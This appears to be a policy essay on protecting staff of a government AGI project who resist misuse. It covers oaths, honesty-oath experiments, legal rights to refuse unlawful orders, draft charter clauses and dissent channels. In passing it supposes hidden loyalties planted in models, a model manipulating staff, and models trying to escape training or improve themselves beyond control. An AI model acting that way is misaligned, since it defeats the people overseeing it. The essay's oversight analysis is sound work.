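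British soldiers swear to be faithful to the monarch and to obey the monarch's orders. This oath would give a soldier little guidance if the prime minister defied Parliament, though it also gives the prime minister no claim to the soldier's personal loyalty. British civil servants normally take no oath.

Members of China's People's Liberation Army promise first to obey the Communist Party's leadership, and later in the same pledge to keep secrets. Civilian state officials have sworn allegiance to the constitution since 2016. But since 2018, Article 1 of that constitution has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of the political system, so an official could hardly invoke the constitution against the Party.

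### What an oath changes

Section 3331 sets no penalty for breaking the American oath. Someone who swore it while planning to break it might in theory face a perjury charge, but prosecutors would have to prove what she intended when she took the oath. In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts oath in which public employees promised to uphold and defend the federal and state constitutions. The majority treated it as a general commitment to constitutional government that created no specific duties, and noted that the state had prosecuted nobody under it since 1948. The Fourteenth Amendment, however, bars people from office if they swore as officials to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection, though the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that states cannot enforce this against candidates for federal office.

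The oath also does not protect people who keep it. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq, arguing that the war was illegal and that his oath obliged him to refuse. The judge at his court-martial would not let him contest the war's legality, so the oath gave him no defence. The case ended in a mistrial, and the Army later discharged him.

An oath can affect conduct. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why officials sometimes resist a president: their incentives differ from his, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them, and they have political, moral and social commitments of their own. An oath could support the last of these. An engineer who objects to planting a hidden loyalty can appeal to a standard that the director also swore to, instead of to her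 private ethics. Colleagues who took the same oath are then less likely to see her refusal as insubordination.

Swearing an oath together may also help staff predict one another's behavior. Suppose each of ten engineers would refuse an order if she expected at least three others to refuse. Even if all ten privately object, they will all comply if each expects to be alone in refusing. By taking a common oath, each learns that the others know the standard. She learns much less about who will act on it, because an opportunist will swear it too if the job requires it.

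People are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. A project could apply this by telling staff each year how many refusals its overseers had upheld, leaving out classified details.

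### Experiments on honesty oaths

Most of the experimental evidence on oaths concerns lying for money. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, reports the largest test. Its 21,506 British and American participants played an online game in which they earned income from a sorting task and paid tax only on the income they reported. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, the ratio of reported to actual income, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points, according to *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) from IESE Business School, which employs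 one of the researchers.

The oaths' effectiveness depended largely on their wording. The most effective oath named the exact behaviour, honest reporting of income from the task, and the second most effective specified that misreporting was forbidden. Appeals to morality or social responsibility had surprisingly little effect. Section 3331 is weakly worded by comparison, because "true faith and allegiance" does not describe any particular act. Two of the oaths, including the most effective, worked better when people retyped them instead of ticking a box. Experts and laypeople failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a project should test its draft on staff before adopting it.

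The engineer also has ties to her director and her team, which the tax game left out. An earlier series of seven experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to her situation. In it, 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico played games for money, such as reporting a die roll that nobody else could see. An honesty oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.72 to 0.88). When participants also had a commitment to a partner, such as a shared reward, the reduction was about 5 per cent and compatible with no effect (0.95, interval 0.86 to 1.06). These ties were slight and created for a short online study, so a team that has worked in secret for two years would presumably influence her more.

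*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that a truth-telling oath reduced lying among future managers when the lie harmed someone else, but had little or no effect when the lie benefited both sides. A director who describes a hidden loyalty as a safeguard for the whole country invites staff to see it as a lie that benefits everyone.

These findings apply only partly to resisting a superior. Nobody ordered the participants in the tax game to lie, honesty cost them a small sum, and they chose soon after swearing. The engineer faces an order from someone who controls her career, perhaps years after her oath, and may doubt that the order is wrong. Even for plain honesty, Zickfeld and colleagues describe the support from earlier field studies as mixed to none. The finding about specific wording probably applies best, because a precise promise removes ambiguity in either setting. The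 percentages do not apply, and a drafter should not count on the oath to produce refusals that the charter's other protections would not produce.

### Who swears, before whom and how often

Everyone on the project's access list should take the oath, including the director and the officials who supervise him. Section 3331 covers people appointed to federal office, so contractors' employees and seconded company staff normally take no oath. Congress could require one, and until it does, the contract can make the oath a condition of access to the project. Civil servants can take a project oath on top of their existing one if Congress requires it, because section 3331 "does not affect other oaths required by law" (reproduced in the Indian Health Service's *Personnel Delegation #19*). Researchers from allied countries may be unable to swear allegiance to another state's constitution, but they could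 promise to respect it and take the rest of the oath unchanged.

New federal employees usually swear in front of a personnel officer while filling in their other forms. A project should instead have the oath administered by someone the director cannot dismiss, such as a federal judge. The oath would be equally valid either way, but staff would meet someone outside the chain of command on their first day. They should also swear aloud and in groups, inside the secure site if necessary, so that each person hears the others.

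Civil servants generally swear an oath once, on appointment. In the tax game, an oath just before reporting worked better than one before the task, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it gives little support for an annual ceremony. The case is stronger for a short statement at the moment of risk. Before a training run begins, the responsible engineers could write out and sign a statement that the data log is complete and that they know of no undisclosed objective. This is close to what the experiments tested. It also has legal force that an oath lacks, because knowingly making a material false statement to the federal government is a crime. Staff who sign such statements every day will stop reading them, so the project should reserve them for a few important steps.

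The evidence on wording favours a list of prohibited acts. The list cannot make those acts unlawful; the charter or the statute behind it must do that. The list will also become outdated, and a director may argue that it allows anything it omits. A general promise followed by a few examples avoids most of these problems. The examples should be acts, never beliefs or associations. In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 academics who refused to sign an anti-communist oath, and so lost people who had just shown they would stand up to an employer. A state court ordered their reinstatement in 1952, and in the 1960s the US Supreme Court struck down several vague loyalty oaths.

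Staff will also sign a secrecy agreement, which the government can enforce. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An engineer would therefore have to weigh an oath that nobody enforces against a secrecy agreement that could ruin her if she broke it. Federal law requires the government's secrecy agreements to state that they do not override an employee's rights to report to Congress or an inspector general. The oath should repeat this in plain words, and staff should sign both documents together.

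### A sample text

A project oath could read as follows.

> I, [name], swear or affirm that I will support and defend the Constitution of the United States. In this work I owe allegiance to no leader, party or company. I will carry out lawful instructions. I will not help anyone misuse the project's systems, whoever gives the order. Misuse includes hiding a loyalty or objective in a model, granting access that the charter forbids, falsifying or disabling records, and using a model to gain or keep public office unlawfully. If I receive such an order, I will refuse it and report it to a person named in the charter. I will protect the project's secrets, but no secrecy agreement prevents me from making that report. I make this promise freely, and I know the director has made it too.

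The first sentence keeps the familiar allegiance to the constitution. The second makes explicit what section 3331 only implies, and it mentions companies because they will still employ much of the workforce.

The promise to carry out "lawful instructions" replaces the vaguer duty to discharge an office faithfully. It also addresses elected governments' reasonable worry that staff will use an oath as cover for obstructing policies they dislike. "Whoever gives the order" covers the president as well as the director. The examples of misuse are acts that an engineer or administrator would recognise in her own work, and the word "includes" means that other acts can also count as misuse.

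The promise to refuse and report is fair only if the charter protects people who keep it. If that protection fails to pass, the drafter should change "will" to "may", because the text would otherwise require staff to sacrifice their careers. The clause commits an engineer to withhold her work and tell someone, but it does not permit her to sabotage a training run or take a model out of the building.

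The secrecy clause states both obligations together, so nobody has to guess which takes priority. The final sentence replaces the old formula about mental reservation. An engineer who confronts the director can remind him of his promise, and so can everyone who heard him swear it.

### Rival claims to the same oath

Two people can swear to the same constitution and reach opposite conclusions about what it requires. On 6 January 2021, Vice President Pence wrote that his oath constrained him from deciding alone which electoral votes to count. Members of the Oath Keepers, a militia that recruited soldiers and police officers by appealing to their oaths, joined the attack on the Capitol that day. A jury later convicted the group's founder of seditious conspiracy. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA files in 2013, said he had kept his oath to the Constitution, but officials accused him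 of betraying his obligations.

In an AGI project, the director might argue that the president's constitutional duty to defend the country justifies a hidden override in the model. An engineer would reply that the override defeats the Constitution, and under the section 3331 oath they could argue indefinitely. If the oath specifically forbids hidden objectives, they only have to establish whether somebody put one in, which the training records can help to answer. People will still disagree about the general promise, and the charter has to name a body outside the project to settle those disagreements, because engineers cannot settle them by each acting on their own reading of the Constitution.

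### Choosing staff for loyalty first

A director who controls hiring can look for people who will interpret any oath as he does. This problem has already come up in ordinary federal recruitment. In January 2025 Trump ordered a plan to hire only highly skilled Americans devoted to the country's "ideals, values, and interests". That May, OPM told agencies to ask applicants four essay questions. One asked how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", and invited them to pick one or two that were significant to them. Democracy Forward (2025) wrote in a complaint for three unions that the administration appeared to want political loyalists at nearly every level of the civil service.

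The government defends the questions as a way for candidates to show their dedication to public service. In June 2025 OPM told agencies to treat the answers like a cover letter, not to score them, and not to impose an "ideological litmus test". Applicants could leave them blank without being disqualified. The Office of Special Counsel concluded that this guidance resolved the concerns it had received. When the unions sued in November, OPM director Scott Kupor called the essays strictly optional and said that hiring decisions "cannot consider political or ideological beliefs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. An employer may fairly ask how a candidate would carry out lawful policy.

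But OPM's *guidance on agency leadership involvement in implementing the merit hiring plan* placed applicants' answers in the package that a committee reviews before approving a job offer. A clarification from OPM (2026) required agencies to ask the questions for most professional grades and for senior scientific posts, the kind of job a government AI researcher would probably apply for. An applicant who skips an optional question also stands out from those who answer it eagerly.

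On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked the question about the president's orders. He found that the unions were likely to show that the government had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs, as Raymond reported in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*. The unions' lawyers said that more than 70,000 job postings had carried the question, and the judge noted that one was for a nuclear materials courier. A union member had said in a sworn statement that she feared an honest answer would hurt her application, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

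The ruling is preliminary, and O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*, 2026). Four days later, The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons* reported that at least 38 job adverts still included the question. Some came from the office of the director of national intelligence, who has since taken charge of the Super Intelligence Force, and one of those stated that all applicants must answer.

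An oath cannot undo this kind of selection, because someone chosen for devotion to a leader may sincerely believe that serving him is serving the Constitution. The charter therefore has to regulate hiring too. It should ban questions about support for any leader or his programme, and require a panel that the director does not appoint to approve each hire. The same rules should bind companies that supply staff, since civil service hiring law does not cover their recruitment. Interviewers could still ask what a candidate would do if a superior told her to falsify a training log.

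## Drafting a right to refuse unlawful tasks

Some staff of a state AGI project may receive an order they believe is unlawful. Whether they can refuse it and keep their jobs depends on which kinds of illegality the refusal right covers, how sure they have to be, and who decides if the director disagrees. Existing laws differ widely on these points.

### Five existing tests

American civil servants long had to obey an order first and complain afterwards, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2016). When Congress considered a right to refuse in 1987, associations of federal managers objected. One told a House hearing that, unless lives were in danger, employees should carry out an order and challenge it later. As a compromise, Congress passed a law in 1989 that barred agencies from punishing employees for refusing orders that would require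 them to "violate a law".

These words did not protect Timothy Rainey, a State Department official. His supervisor ordered him to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had let go. Rainey refused because he thought this would break federal procurement regulations, and the supervisor took away some of his duties. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal employment cases, ruled that "a law" meant a statute, so the clause did not protect someone who refused to break a regulation. The judges conceded that his policy arguments had some force, but left any change to Congress. A year later, Congress added the words "rule, or regulation" in the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017).

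Those three words do not settle whether the employee has to be right. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in its report on the bill, *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), that a reasonable belief should be enough, but the enacted text does not mention belief. *Civil Servant Suits* (2014), a Yale Law Journal note, had already found the point unsettled.

Judges have shown little sympathy for employees who refuse an order without being sure it is unlawful. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, a man who would not answer an investigator's questions had only an "unsupported subjective belief" that the investigation was illegal. In *Watson v. Department of Transportation* (1992), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of an employee who had refused a drug test he considered unconstitutional, because the law on such tests was unsettled at the time. A civil servant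 should therefore assume that her refusal will be protected only if she is right and the law is clear.

Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal" (also called manifestly unlawful), such as an order to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful. Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order.

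Soldiers who obey an unlawful order can plead that they acted under orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This defence failed for Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968. War on the Rocks recounts the court's view that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known it was illegal to slaughter defenceless civilians. But many unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. Soldiers who obey one of these have a defence, whereas those who refuse must persuade a judge that the order was unlawful. Most orders to misuse an AGI project would be of this kind, because the tasks involved, such as adding files to a training set, do not look like atrocities.

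The military rules also work badly when the project's director is a civilian. Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, explains that the main offences of disobeying a direct order cover orders from officers and other members of the armed forces. Prosecutors could hardly use them against a general who refused the President. The same reasoning would apply to a uniformed engineer who refused a civilian director, though the director could still have the engineer removed from the project.

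Nuclear workers have a right closer to what a project needs. Under section 5851 of Title 42, an employer may not punish a worker who refuses to take part in a practice that breaks federal nuclear law, if she has told the employer what is illegal about it. In a 1984 decision, the Secretary of Labor protected refusals based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the work was unsafe. That protection lasted only until managers had investigated and adequately explained why the work was safe, so the employer could end a refusal without punishing anyone. Section 5851 would not help an AI engineer, even at a nuclear laboratory, unless her task broke nuclear law.

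Workplace safety law lets workers refuse a task with less certainty, but only if the danger is graver. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent, two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects workers who reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and lack the time to call in an inspector. The court stressed that the rule did not let workers order the employer to repair the screen or to clear other people from the area.

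A German federal civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her superior at once and, if he upholds it, raise her doubts with the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out but no longer bears responsibility for it, and she can demand the confirmation in writing. However, she does not have to carry out an act that violates human dignity or that she can recognise as a crime or a regulatory offence, and a superior's confirmation does not excuse her if she does.

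| Model | What the law protects | If the worker is mistaken | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil service | Refusing to break a law, rule or regulation | Probably no protection | The agency can give it to someone else |
| US military | Refusing an order that is in fact unlawful | She may be guilty of disobedience | The commander can give it to someone else |
| US nuclear industry | Refusing to break nuclear law, after telling the employer why | Protection for a reasonable belief until the employer explains | The employer can give it to someone else |
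| US workplace safety | Refusing work that she reasonably fears could kill or seriously injure her | Protection if the fear was reasonable | Other workers may carry on |
| German civil service | Objecting to any doubtful order; refusing recognisable offences | She must obey once a second superior confirms the order | It goes ahead after confirmation |

### Choosing the terms

Suppose an engineer is 70 per cent sure that an order is unlawful. If the charter protects her only when she is right, she has a 30 per cent chance of ending her career by refusing, and many people would comply at those odds. A reasonable-belief test protects her even if she is wrong, but it excludes hunches, since she has to point to facts she knew or advice she took. The test will delay some lawful work, because a few sincere refusals will be mistaken. OPM's *Will an employee who has direct contact with the public*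 already lets federal staff refuse an assignment that they reasonably believe would put them in physical danger, though it otherwise tells them to obey first and complain later. A charter can extend this exception to orders that staff reasonably believe are unlawful.

The drafter also has to list the kinds of law that count. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, read the Follow the Rules Act as covering the Constitution. They may be right, but the Act left the phrase "a law" unchanged, and the Federal Circuit had thought it unlikely that the phrase included a court order. Gotbaum and O'Keefe describe Social Security staff who kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency access to records after a court had prohibited it, because they feared dismissal. A charter should therefore name the Constitution, statutes, court orders, regulations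 and the charter itself. Regulations alone are a weak basis for refusal, because an agency can repeal its own rules before it gives the order.

Including the Constitution lets staff cite its broad phrases to support almost any objection. The drafter can limit this by tying reasonableness to what courts have already decided. An engineer could then refuse to help punish people for their opinions, which the First Amendment plainly forbids, but could not base a refusal on a novel theory of presidential power.

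Refusal can be a right or a duty. US military law punishes soldiers who disobey lawful orders but does not make it a crime to fail to disobey unlawful ones, although Army doctrine says that soldiers must disobey them. Maurer would treat obedience to an unlawful order as dereliction of duty and make it an offence to issue such an order knowingly or recklessly. For an AGI project, a general duty to refuse would be harsh, because it would punish engineers who misjudged a hard legal question under pressure. A duty that covers a short list of acts, and applies only if the engineer knows what she is doing, avoids that problem and matches the promise in the sample oath. For everything else, a right is enough. The German rule on written confirmation is worth copying in either case, since a director who wants to be able to deny an order later will hesitate to sign it.

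The charter also has to say whether work stops while someone reviews the refusal. Stopping every time would let one person delay the whole project with a weak claim, but never stopping would let the director finish the task before the review begins, and a model that he has altered and copied may be impossible to recall. A task that may be on the list of forbidden acts should therefore wait a few days for a ruling. In ordinary disputes, the director may assign another engineer, but he should have to show her the first engineer's objection before she takes on the task.

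In the ordinary civil service, the Merit Systems Protection Board decides whether an order was lawful. But Gotbaum and O'Keefe note that the Supreme Court has recently let the President dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and officials he can dismiss would risk their jobs by ruling against his order. A federal judge would be safer because judges have life tenure. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance offers a model, because its judges already read classified files and can act quickly. That court usually hears only from the government, so an engineer's lawyer would need an explicit right to appear.

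Congress would have to provide for this review expressly. In 2012 ten immigration agents sued over President Obama's policy of not deporting some people who had come to the country as children. They argued that the law required them to begin deportations and that they risked discipline if they disobeyed the policy. According to *Civil Servant Suits*, a federal court agreed that they had standing to sue but dismissed the case because Congress had made the employment complaint system their only route.

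### When a legal opinion approves the order

Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually has the last word on what the law allows. Its opinions bind agencies by long custom, but they don't bind courts. O'Keefe and colleagues list the growing use of these opinions to "effectively immunize legally dubious actions" as one of the recent strains on American checks and balances.

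A government legal opinion that approves an order can make an engineer's legal right to refuse it useless in practice. Her agency will treat the order as lawful, so an internal reviewer will almost certainly rule against her. A judge who applies a reasonable-belief test may doubt that a programmer had good grounds to disagree with the government's lawyers. If the opinion is classified, she may never see it, and her own lawyer cannot answer it. Her colleagues also have less reason to join her, because prosecutors rarely charge people who relied on official advice.

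This has happened before. In August 2002 the office defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could use waterboarding. It also argued that Congress could not restrict interrogations that the President ordered as commander-in-chief. The department withdrew the main opinion in 2004, but in 2009 the attorney general said he would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within the advice. In November 2025 news reports described a classified opinion that participants in US strikes on suspected drug boats would not face prosecution. According to Maurer, most expert commentators considered those strikes illegal.

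One reply is to forbid particular acts by name, as the sample oath does, which leaves lawyers less room for interpretation. But lawyers can accept that a statute forbids an act and still claim that the President may override the statute, as in the second argument of 2002.

Staff also need legal advice from someone outside the chain of command, because internal lawyers are easy to remove. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force and, Maurer reports, called them potential "roadblocks". Gotbaum and O'Keefe point employees to volunteer groups such as The Orders Project, but those lawyers may not be able to hear classified facts. The project should therefore pay for a small panel of cleared lawyers whom the director cannot choose or dismiss. In the Guantánamo military trials, defence lawyers with clearances already oppose the government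 that pays many of them.

The third reply is a quick ruling from a judge who is free to reject the opinion. This works only if the charter requires the government to hand over the opinion and sets a deadline in days.

### One order under two drafts

A director tells an engineer to retrain a model to stop refusing to help target domestic critics. Officials want to use it to compile files on journalists and protest organisers and to draft messages meant to turn their employers against them. A classified Justice Department opinion approves the plan on the ground that the critics are spreading a foreign government's propaganda. The first draft of the charter follows the federal statute closely.

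> No one may punish a member of staff for refusing an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation.

The engineer would struggle to name a law that she herself would break. The Privacy Act generally stops agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for authorised law enforcement, and other officials would keep the records. Retraining a model is normally legal. She would also have to be right about all this, and she may not be allowed to read the legal opinion she is disputing. Even if she refused, the director could give the task to a colleague that afternoon. A lawyer would probably advise her to comply or resign.

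The second draft is longer.

> 1. Staff may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it would violate the Constitution, a statute, a court order, a regulation or this charter, or would help someone else violate one of these.
> 2. Staff must refuse a task they know is a prohibited act. Prohibited acts include changing a model so that it will help anyone monitor, discredit or harm people because of their political views.
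> 3. Anyone who refuses must give written reasons to a supervisor and the reviewing court within one day.
> 4. The project must suspend a task that may be a prohibited act until the court rules. The court must rule within seven days. The project may give any other task to someone else, who must first see the written reasons.
> 5. A government legal opinion does not by itself make a refusal unreasonable. The government must show the court and the refuser's cleared lawyer any opinion it relies on.
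> 6. If the court finds the task lawful, the right to refuse it ends, but no one may punish an earlier refusal made in good faith.

This draft charter forbids the change itself, so she does not need a legal argument under the Privacy Act. She writes down what the director asked for and sends it to the court. The retraining stops for up to a week, and the director cannot ask a colleague to do it instead. Her lawyer reads the opinion and can point out, for example, that it contains no evidence of foreign links for most of the people on the list. Her written reasons also help if she later has to prove why the director punished her. The Federal Circuit (2017) describes an employee whose refusal claim failed at the first hearing because he could not produce evidence that his agency had retaliated for a refusal.

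The second draft also has weaknesses. The director might describe the task as reducing unnecessary refusals, and sometimes that would be true. A counterterrorism analyst may need a model that will examine threats of violence from a domestic group, and a badly trained model might refuse. The phrase "because of their political views" permits that work, but the court would have to examine the training examples and the people named in them to tell whether the phrase applied. The director could also divide the task so that no engineer sees its purpose, and then none of them "knows" that it is a prohibited act. The charter should therefore require a signed statement of purpose for every change to what a model refuses to do.

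Government lawyers could still argue that the second clause interferes with the President's constitutional powers. Under the draft, however, they would have to make that argument in court, where someone can oppose it, rather than in a secret memo.

### Letting any engineer halt a training run

A training run continues even if a worker refuses a task. For urgent dangers, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical worker halt the run at once by contacting one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in that role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learnt to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the worker would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go within several more hours to the project's board and a senior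 official in the executive branch. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

Her precedents come from industry. At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains.

To guard against sabotage, she would require senior approval for any halt of more than an hour. She also considers a weaker version, in which staff may only request a halt and the compliance or risk team quickly decides. That would be enough if dangerous behaviour developed slowly. But she argues that nobody can yet rule out a system that improves itself beyond human control within hours or even minutes, so the most cautious policy is to let every member of staff stop a run immediately.

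The delay from honest mistakes looks tolerable. If 300 technical staff each wrongly halted the main run once a year for an hour, the project would lose 300 hours, or about 3.4 per cent of the year, plus the time to restart. A saboteur would halt the run more than once, so after a person's first unjustified halt, the charter could require a second member of staff to agree to their next one.

This power is more useful against a dangerous model than against a dishonest director. An hour's delay will not stop a plan that takes months, and if the director picks the designated person, he may learn within minutes who objected. When someone calls a halt because they suspect misuse, their report should therefore go to the board or the court without passing through teams that answer to him.

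### What refusals have achieved

In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials forced President Bush to change a secret surveillance programme. After the attacks of September 2001, he had let the NSA collect communications without the usual court orders. He renewed the programme every few weeks, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. Early in 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that part of it had no adequate legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. On 10 March two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside, and he also refused to sign.

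Bush renewed the programme without them. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others then prepared to resign, and within days the President agreed to changes. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk until July, when the surveillance court approved a version of that collection under a different law. The refusals forced the government to get a court's approval for part of the surveillance, but the surveillance continued.

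An AGI engineer would find this hard to repeat. The White House wanted the officials' signatures because of the posts they held, and the officials were ready to resign together in an election year. They also controlled the office that writes the legal opinions. The public did not hear of the programme until December 2005, so public pressure played no part at the time.

The South Korean refusals of December 2024 took place within hours and partly in view of television cameras. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to later testimony, he told the special forces commander to drag lawmakers out of the building, and the commander did not obey. Another officer testified that he had told reinforcements to stop short of the assembly. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to lift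 martial law. Forethought judges that the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and said parliament had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

These refusals were only partial. The special forces commander had already sent troops into the assembly, and prosecutors later charged him for his role. Slow and reluctant obedience was enough because parliament needed only a few hours to act. In an AGI project, a delay would help as much only if a court, a board or Congress learned of the order in time to act.

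### The dispute over the lawmakers' video

American politicians now disagree about whether it is proper even to remind people of the right to refuse. On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders, but did not name any specific order. At the time, the Trump administration was striking suspected drug boats and sending National Guard troops into Democratic-led cities. President Trump accused the six of sedition.

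Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for having "counseled disobedience" and moved to reduce his retired rank and pension. Kelly sued in January 2026. Federal prosecutors also sought charges against all six, but a grand jury declined to indict them. Two days later, on 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment as a violation of free speech, as Rizzo reported in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. Kelly's lawyers cited a 2016 speech in which Hegseth said the military would not follow unlawful orders.

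The government filed notice of appeal on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed ready to reject the government's case, Cole (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*. One of the two said the naval academy teaches every student what Kelly had said. The third judge seemed at least somewhat sympathetic to the government. A drafter should check whether the court has since ruled.

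The Pentagon's central claim was that Kelly had encouraged troops to reject lawful orders. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* replies that he spoke clearly of illegal ones. The underlying worry is reasonable, because a general warning that names no order could lead soldiers to doubt lawful ones. Listing forbidden acts reduces that risk.

Leon's ruling concerned what a retired officer may say and did not change the test for refusing an order. He noted that the military may punish serving members for insubordinate speech, so an officer on the project who repeated Kelly's words to her team could not rely on the ruling. Civilian staff may not know their rights, since Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that most federal employees have never heard of the Follow the Rules Act. A charter should require the project to teach staff when they may refuse, and should protect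 anyone who explains the rule to a colleague.

### Refusal in an elected government

An elected president can fairly object that unelected staff could block his policies. The problem is worse in an AGI project, where perhaps ten people can do a particular job and may share the same politics. If all ten refuse, they have in effect vetoed the policy. The immigration agents' case shows that this danger exists under presidents of either party. Supporters of letting engineers refuse President Trump face the question of whether those agents should have been free to refuse President Obama. The Justice Department argued in that case that employees cannot act on their "personal opinion about what the law requires".

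The reply is that someone who refuses withholds only her own labour. She does not choose the policy, and she cannot stop the government from asking someone else or from winning in court. A general right would cover only orders that she reasonably believes are illegal, not policy disagreements. The law itself was also made by elected people. *Civil Servant Suits* argues that a court that hears such a dispute can prevent officials from frustrating the will of Congress, so refusing to hear it may be the less democratic choice.

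There is little evidence of mass refusals so far. *Civil Servant Suits* found that only a handful of reported federal cases had cited the 1989 clause in 25 years. When Congress widened the clause in 2017, the Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because staff may have stayed quiet because they didn't know their rights or were afraid to use them, and a charter that fixed both problems would lead to more refusals.

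The reply is also less convincing when the work has to stop. Under the second draft, one engineer can delay an elected president's order for a week. This power is defensible only because the list of prohibited acts is short, an elected legislature wrote it, and a judge must rule quickly. Lengthening the list or dropping the deadline would strengthen the objection.

If the judge upholds the order, the engineer must do the work or leave. All ten engineers might still resign, as employees are free to do under any charter. The government would then have to persuade them to stay, find other people, or give the work to AI agents.

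## Setting up channels to inspectors general and Congress

A director can give a refused task to someone more willing, so an engineer who wants to stop the task has to report it to someone who has authority over the director and may lawfully receive the secret information. The charter needs one channel for settling honest disputes inside the project and another for reporting evidence of misuse outside it.

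### Settling disputes inside the project

Many disagreements on an AGI project will be technical. A researcher may think a safety test is too weak, and her manager may disagree in good faith. Several agencies have dissent channels for disagreements like this. Some only make leaders aware of a disagreement, while others try to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have a channel that resolves disagreements.

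The State Department's Dissent Channel mostly makes leaders aware of concerns. Since 1971 diplomats have used it to send the secretary of state their objections to policy, and the department's planning staff write a reply. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, about two dozen officials at the embassy there used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Secretary Antony Blinken later said he had read their cable and replied, but the officials had no means of making anyone act on it.

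At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, a three-person panel reviews a staff member's objection to a safety decision. Ideally the panelists know the subject and work outside her chain of command. She can appeal if she thinks they have not dealt with her concern. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt this process for AGI by opening it to contractors and putting the project's internal auditors on the panel. Because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, the dissenter could stay anonymous while a surrogate argued her case.

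Anonymity is hard to protect on a small project. If only five people have seen a training file, the director can guess who objected to it. The auditors could make this harder by questioning several teams at once, and the charter could forbid attempts to identify the dissenter. The charter should also set a deadline for the panel's decision, since a panel that seeks consensus may not reach it before the training run ends.

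Some warnings are too urgent to go through a panel first. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could transmit it. She would let contractors write them too, and send each one simultaneously to the president and the relevant project teams, which would suit an emergency such as a model escaping control. In case the president or the director is the problem, each message should also go to congressional leaders, and the NSA should have no power to hold it back.

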